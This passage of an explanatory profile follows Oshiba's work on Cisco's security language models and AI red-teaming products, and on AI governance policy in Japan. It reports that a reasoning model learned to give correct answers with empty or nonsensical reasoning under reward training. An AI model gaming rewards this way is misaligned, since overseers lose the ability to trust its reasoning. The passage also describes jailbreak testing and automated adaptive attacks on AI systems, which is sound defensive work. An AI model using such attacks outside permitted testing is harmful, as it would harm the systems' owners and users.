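It fails if testing changes how much a company uses the model, and Oshiba expected that it would. He told Help Net Security that validation gives organisations "the confidence to scale models in production", and that many firms were holding back generative products over security worries. Suppose testing removes seven of a model's ten equally harmful faults, and the reassured company then uses it for five times as many decisions. The total harm rises by half. The model's benefits also rise, and may well outweigh the added harm. But since total harm can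 rise even when testing removes faults, a company should count the harm after release instead of relying on the test result.

### Language models for security staff

Oshiba's published work after the sale to Cisco is about building AI that helps security staff, rather than testing other people's AI. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), which lists him among its 18 authors, introduced Foundation-Sec-8B. The team took Llama 3.1-8B, a free language model from Meta with eight billion adjustable settings, and trained it further on text about computer security. They collected four tebibytes of raw web material and discarded more than 99% of it, leaving about 25 gibibytes of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

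In August, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), again including Oshiba, turned this base model into a chat model that follows instructions, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. The table shows each model's share of correct answers, with the corresponding Llama model's score in brackets. The first test covers identifying the type of programming weakness behind a known security flaw, the second broad security knowledge and the third general knowledge.

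| Model | Cause of a flaw (CTIBench-RCM) | Security knowledge (SecBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, April 2025 | 0.720 (0.630) | 0.723 (0.735) | 0.593 (0.617) |
| Chat, August 2025 | 0.692 (0.558) | 0.685 (0.723) | 0.602 (0.679) |

The extra training made both models much better at tracing flaws to their causes and slightly worse at most other things. On the first test, the base model scored slightly higher than a Llama model almost nine times its size, which scored 0.709, but the gap is within the variation between runs. Training on five billion tokens about security did not improve answers to the general security questions in SecBench, so a buyer would have to know which task the model was for.

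Weerawardhena and colleagues also checked popular training datasets for questions from the tests. One dataset, whose makers had openly drawn on CTIBench, overlapped with 75% to 92% of the flaw-tracing questions, depending on the comparison method. A model trained on it could score well by remembering answers. This check applies model validation, in Oshiba's sense, to the test itself.

The chat model had no special training to resist attempts to talk it into breaking its rules, and Weerawardhena and colleagues warn that it may produce unsafe or false answers. It handled 92% of 400 malicious requests safely. With LlamaGuard, a separate program that filters inputs and outputs, the figure rose to 99%, cutting failures from about 32 to about four. The Cisco paper thus applies the firewall idea, but with another company's filter. The requests were simple, though, and a determined attacker would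 rewrite a request after each refusal.

A third model followed in January 2026, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Oshiba also co-authored. Yang, Li and colleagues trained the base model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which raised the flaw-tracing score to 75.3%. On newer flaws that the model could not have seen in training, it scored 70.4%. Because the training rewarded only correct final answers, the model learned to give them with empty or nonsensical reasoning, in some cases the single word "No" for every question, so its correct answers concealed a failure to reason. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning. The model then wrote out its reasoning again, but the penalty doesn't check whether that reasoning is correct.

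None of the three papers lists what each author contributed. Oshiba's name appears near the end of each author list, close to Singer's, where research teams often put their managers. He may have managed the work, which would fit a director of engineering, but this is only a guess.

### Cisco AI Defense in late 2026

The testing business continued in Cisco AI Defense, a product for finding, testing and protecting a company's AI systems. *Security for AI / AI Agent Defense Claw* (三澤, 2026), a set of slides by a member of Cisco's security business in Japan, traces the product to the purchase of Robust Intelligence. The slides describe Cisco's strategy as first identifying a company's AI systems, then validating them, protecting them and monitoring them in operation. Identification comes first because a security department can't test a chatbot if it doesn't know that a sales team has set one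 up.

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, Chang and Varakantam (2026) say that the standard version of the testing, as of November 2026, ran through thousands of known techniques and types of content in minutes. It checked for problems that nearly any AI application might have, such as leaks of sensitive data. Chang and Varakantam concede that it cannot fully cover risks specific to one organisation's application.

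For those, Cisco sells an adaptive version. The customer describes in plain language what must not happen, for instance that a lender's assistant must never reveal one borrower's income to another. The software analyzes the target, generates attacks to cause that result, and adapts them to the target's replies. The customer can then build a custom filter against whatever it finds. Cisco announced that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos would strengthen the software's attacks. Customers do not get open access to the model. They may use it only on systems they have permission to test, and a named person must be responsible for each test.

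Adaptive testing partly answers the objection about unknown failures, because nobody has to write the attack in advance, but somebody still has to specify the harm to test for. A lender that never thought to ask about monthly incomes in an annual field would not learn about them from the tests. The common problems that Chang and Varakantam list are also mostly attacks and harmful content, not mistakes by the customer's engineers.

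Cisco's move to agents, AI systems that act through other software on a user's behalf, bears out one of Oshiba's predictions. When Help Net Security asked him in 2024 about the next five to ten years, he called agents "nascent" and expected attacks on the systems connected to them. Two years later, Chang and Varakantam treat such attacks as a present danger. AI Defense grew out of the company Oshiba co-founded, but that alone doesn't show that he designed its current tests.

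## The AI Governance Association and Oshiba's work in Japan

In Japan, Oshiba has worked on AI risk mainly through an industry association that grew out of his company. Robust Intelligence held an "AI Risk Management Summit" in Tokyo in December 2023. Executives from 46 organisations attended, including the bank Mizuho, the telephone company SoftBank and the online marketplace Mercari. Singer gave the keynote on the company's three classes of risk. A policy panel followed, at which the AI Governance Association (AIGA) was announced. Companies were to use the association to compare how they govern AI and to make proposals to policymakers. Oshiba gave the closing remarks. Robust Intelligence reports that he reflected on the day's discussions but does not describe any particular argument he made.

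The opening speaker was Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house who chaired the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). He spoke warmly of the industry and stressed responsible risk management. More than 25 companies had already joined AIGA, and Robust Intelligence took charge of running it.

AIGA became a legal entity in October 2024, weeks after Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence. Incorporation gave AIGA a board and made it separate from the company, though there is no evidence that the sale prompted the change. AIGA had 67 member companies that month, according to its introductory slides, *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から見える企業実務の課題* (2024). By November 2025 it had 126.

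In December 2025 Oshiba was one of AIGA's three representative directors, who can act on the association's behalf under Japanese law. Sakuma, who heads the secretariat, lists the others as Masashi Namatame, the chief digital officer of the insurance group Tokio Marine, and Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Smart Governance. Sakuma also presents most of the association's documents. Oshiba's title doesn't show that he wrote them, so they are evidence of AIGA's positions rather than of his own.

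### Policy work in a country of voluntary rules

An association like this matters more in Japan than it would in a country with strict AI laws. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Japanese approach as "soft law", in which the government publishes non-binding guidelines and encourages businesses to follow them. The main text is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024. Parliament passed an AI Act in May 2025, but it did little to change this approach. According to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), the act has 28 articles, only one of which is really addressed to companies, and no penalties.

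CSIS argues that this can work because most Japanese businesses accept such norms. But it also says that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious people ignore them, so the approach mostly reduces unintended harm at large companies. Robust Intelligence's early customers had worried about a similar problem, mistakes by their own engineers.

AIGA soon began lobbying. On 21 February 2024, about ten weeks after Taira opened the summit, it appeared before his project team. The same month it commented on the draft AI Guidelines for Business and on the government's position on copyright. The party was then considering something stricter than guidelines. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft from the team's working group, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) asked whether the most advanced models needed their own law. According to CSIS, the bill outline that followed would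 have required businesses working with such systems to notify and report to the government. The lawyer Jun Okada, one of the draft's five contributors, was an expert member of AIGA by October 2024.

In April, apparently on the 10th, AIGA submitted an opinion to the project team. The next day the team published the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), which made voluntary action the basis of policy and limited binding law to the necessary minimum. The opinion almost certainly came too late to shape the paper. The February appearance might have influenced it, but the party needed little persuading because it wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world.

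In October 2024, AIGA made a proposal on the legal framework for AI, drawing on a survey of its members. A government study group had been discussing the framework since July. The group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), recommended that the government set guidelines, that businesses cooperate with them, and that officials conduct fact-finding and give advice. The 2025 act largely follows that plan.

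AIGA's 2024 slides list the subjects of its proposals, and Sakuma presented its demands in November 2025 to a Cabinet Secretariat panel on the use of data. He said standards should vary with the risk of each use and set goals without prescribing a technique. Under such a standard, the supermarket with the fruit-recognising cameras could meet a limit on overcharging by having an employee check doubtful items, without having to buy software. Sakuma also asked that companies get something for complying, such as priority in certain procurement, recognition under other standards, or ways of transferring risk. At the time, he was also a policy adviser to the Cabinet Secretariat on data use.

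AIGA had commented on the AI Guidelines for Business from outside, but by 2026 it was helping to revise them. The communications ministry's *令和7年度の活動について* (2026) assigns the main work on the guidelines to a study group on AI governance. Sakuma has a seat there as AIGA's executive director, according to the ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 AIガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026), the list of members on 7 August. He is one of more than twenty members, and Google, Amazon Web Services and SoftBank also have seats. The rules may get stricter, since the government committed in its July 2026 plan to keep the whole system, including the act, under review.

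### What AI Governance Navi measures

Non-binding guidelines leave companies to decide how to apply them. To help, AIGA offers its members AI Governance Navi, a questionnaire for scoring the maturity of their own AI governance. Version 1.1, from 2025, has 36 items in five areas.

| Area | Items | An example | Members' position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and processes | 6 | A company policy on AI | Ahead, though many do not yet update their rules as technology and law change |
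| Awareness and training | 5 | Defining the skills that staff need | Training is common, definitions of skills are unfinished |
| Organisation | 5 | Making clear who in management is responsible | Ahead, but many have not settled how to handle AI incidents |
| Measures against particular risks | 10 | Technical defences against attack | Ahead on personal data and copyright, behind on misuse and attack |
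| Transparency and accountability | 10 | Technical checks by a third party | Behind |

Members have scored themselves at least three times. Fifteen companies averaged 2.70 in the 2024 trial. According to Sakuma, 35 companies averaged 2.51 in April 2025, and 37 averaged 2.50 in September.

These numbers are hard to interpret because AIGA's slides do not give the ends of the scale. The slides divide the items into those that average at least 2.5 and those that average less, but 2.5 is the midpoint of both a 1-to-4 scale and a 0-to-5 scale. An average of 2.50 probably means "about halfway", but it doesn't show whether a company at that level has a written plan or a working control.

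The three figures also do not establish a decline, because both the participating companies and the questionnaire changed between rounds. In April, companies that develop AI averaged 2.71, while those that only use it averaged 2.2. If only the developers had answered, the result would have been almost exactly that of the trial, without any company having improved or worsened. Changing the questionnaire can have a similar effect. If a company gives itself 3 on each of 33 items, and a new version adds three items on which it scores 1, its average drops to 2.83 although nothing in the company has changed.

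Self-scores are also hard to interpret because a company may mark itself down as it learns. A lender that has never attacked its own loan model may believe that its defences are adequate. If a first serious test exposes weaknesses, its score may fall in the year its governance improves. Governance could therefore have improved, worsened or stayed the same between April and September, even though the average scores were nearly identical. Establishing a trend would require the same companies to answer the same questions, preferably with somebody from outside checking a sample of the answers.

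The pattern within each round is more informative, because the same companies scored the items at the same time. It has also been fairly stable. Organisation scored highest in the trial and again in April, and Sakuma found much the same distribution in September. Companies had written rules and named responsible people, but had made much less progress on technical defences, continuous monitoring and outside checks. One anonymous company reported that it assessed risks only during planning and before launch, and was still considering regular checks afterwards. Oshiba was worried about this gap when he argued that testing should continue for as long as a model is in use. The gap mattered in practice for nine of the 37 companies in September, which had at least one use in which AI output reached outsiders without a person checking it.

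Sakuma suggests that companies that only use AI score so low on measures against particular risks because they often buy it as an online service and, with little access to the model, leave safety to the supplier. That seems right, and it means that a low score does not necessarily indicate higher risk, since a company that relies on a careful supplier may run less risk than one that builds its own defences badly.

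The areas where members did well raise doubts about a policy of voluntary effort. Among particular risks, companies had made the most progress on personal data and copyright, which Sakuma himself describes as already covered by law. They had done the least about misuse and attacks, where they mainly had guidance. Legal duties may not fully explain this, because companies have had privacy and copyright lawyers for decades and are new to attacks on models. But the pattern is what one would expect if binding rules move companies faster than advice does.

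Even these results probably make Japanese companies look better at AI governance than they are overall. Well under half of AIGA's members responded, and all of them were already interested enough in governance to join the association.

The Japan Deep Learning Association, a separate body, has set up a certificate for companies' AI governance. Its chairman, the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, explained it in a sponsored interview, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*. The association examines whether a company knows which AI it uses, has a unit responsible for the risks, assesses them and responds to them. This outside check is firmer evidence than a company's own score, but it covers core organisational arrangements, which AIGA's members already rated among their strengths. It provides less evidence about the technical testing that they rated low.

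### A return that counts expected losses

Navi can show a company where it is weak but not how much to spend on the weakness. AIGA tried to help with that in *Management Decision-Making and Governance in the AI Era* (2025), a strategy report on which the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai advised. (He, too, sits on the ministry's study group.) It proposes adjusting a standard measure of profitability, the return on invested capital, for AI risk:

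risk-adjusted return = (after-tax operating profit − expected AI loss) ÷ (invested capital + added cost of controls)

The expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a lender invests 200 in a system for grading loans and earns 30 a year from it after tax. It estimates a 10% chance each year of a failure costing 200, so the expected loss is 20 a year. Without controls, the return is (30 − 20) ÷ 200, or 5%. The lender considers spending 20 on tests and monitoring that would cut the chance of failure to 4% and the expected loss to 8. The return would rise to (30 − 8) ÷ (200 + 20), or 10%, so the controls look like a very good investment.

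The formula is useful because it puts safety and profit into one calculation. A manager who sees only the profit of 30 will think the system returns 15% and regard any control as a cost. The formula can also show that a control costs more than it is worth.

AIGA warns that the simplified formula may somewhat overstate the return because it treats the whole cost of controls as a capital investment. In the lender's case, this treatment determines whether the controls appear worthwhile. If the 20 spent on controls is a yearly expense, such as a software subscription, it belongs in the numerator. At a tax rate of 30%, it reduces after-tax profit by 14, and the return is (30 − 14 − 8) ÷ 200, or 4%, which is lower than the 5% the lender gets without controls.

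The probability of failure matters as much, and it is mostly a guess. Suppose the 20 is still a one-off investment and the controls still prevent six failures in ten. If the chance of failure without controls is 2% instead of 10%, the return is 13.0% without them and 12.9% with them. Few companies have enough experience of AI failures to tell 2% from 10%, so whoever estimates the probability largely determines the result.

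The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't affect the company. Sakuma's slides separate risks to the business from risks to society, such as discrimination by a faulty system. But if the lender's model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants, the formula counts their losses only to the extent that they sue, complain or take their business elsewhere. A company could follow the formula and still impose large losses on people who can't make it pay for them.

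### The testing vendor and the board

Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in AIGA's work, since it administered the association and sold the kind of testing that AIGA encouraged companies to do. At a rough count, six of Navi's 36 items describe work its products could help with: wrong outputs, biased outputs, misuse, attacks, continuous risk management and technical checks by a third party. Members scored lowest on several of these items, among others, so AIGA's survey is also evidence of demand for such products. In the April round, one potential customer wrote that it chose models with built-in filters but had not yet adopted a third-party firewall.

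The commercial interest remained after the sale to Cisco, because Oshiba was a representative director while working at Cisco, which still sells such tests.

AIGA's recommendations are themselves the best answer to the suspicion. About thirty of Navi's items require no product of this kind. It is also odd for a firewall vendor to ask the government for standards that don't prescribe a technique, since it would gain far more from a rule requiring firewalls. The low scores came from the companies themselves, which had little reason to invent weaknesses.

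The board also offers some protection, though less than it seems to. Of its eight directors in December 2025, four came from Tokio Marine, the recruitment group Recruit, the telephone company KDDI and the bank MUFG, all large organisations that would have to pay for any unnecessary testing. But half of the board has ties to firms that could gain from more spending on governance. Habuka's firm advises organisations on governing technology, and Sakuma has worked on that advice. The eighth director, Tomoharu Hase, is a partner in Deloitte's Japanese audit firm, which is well placed to supply outside checks. The Silicon Valley Japan Platform's 2023 notice also named Tokio Marine and Deloitte among the organisations that trusted Robust Intelligence.

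A mixed board can restrain one seller, but it can't correct for an interest that all its members share. Large companies that use AI generally prefer guidelines to penalties, whether or not they buy testing software. Nobody on the board represents people who are refused loans or overcharged because of a model. The ministry's study group, by contrast, has a member from a national federation of housewives, which campaigns for consumers. AIGA's checklist is a sensible guide to what a company should examine, and a vendor's involvement does little to weaken it. AIGA's policy proposals are better read as arguments for the interests of big business.

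The same care applies to AIGA's work on training. GARP, an American association of risk managers, has partnered with AIGA to hold events and widen access to GARP's certificate in AI risk, which is now available in Japanese. Staff who understand how models fail would help with one of the gaps that Navi found. But GARP has an interest in promoting its certificate, and what a certified employee has learned may have little effect on what the employer does.

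### Between Japan and the United States

Oshiba also sits on the executive committee of the Silicon Valley Japan Platform, a network that connects businesses in the two places. He spoke there in 2023 about faults and misuse of AI, and joined the committee some time after the sale to Cisco. The platform's welcome notice praised his experience in building AI and "fostering responsible innovation", but it lists no AI policy duties for him. The appointment places him among people who can introduce Japanese companies to American technology, which is roughly what he had done with his own company.

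Oshiba also spoke on a panel, posted by GLOBIS in January 2026, about a subject further from model testing. Its title translates roughly as "Survival strategy in the age of co-creation with AI: how Japan can stay independent between American and Chinese hegemony". The other speakers were Shunsuke Aoki, a co-founder of the self-driving company Turing, the University of Tokyo researcher Tatsuya Daikoku and a policy manager from Google. The listing doesn't include Oshiba's arguments. His own career shows how hard the question is, since his company, which was American-funded and is now American-owned, had organised much of Japanese industry's discussion of AI governance.
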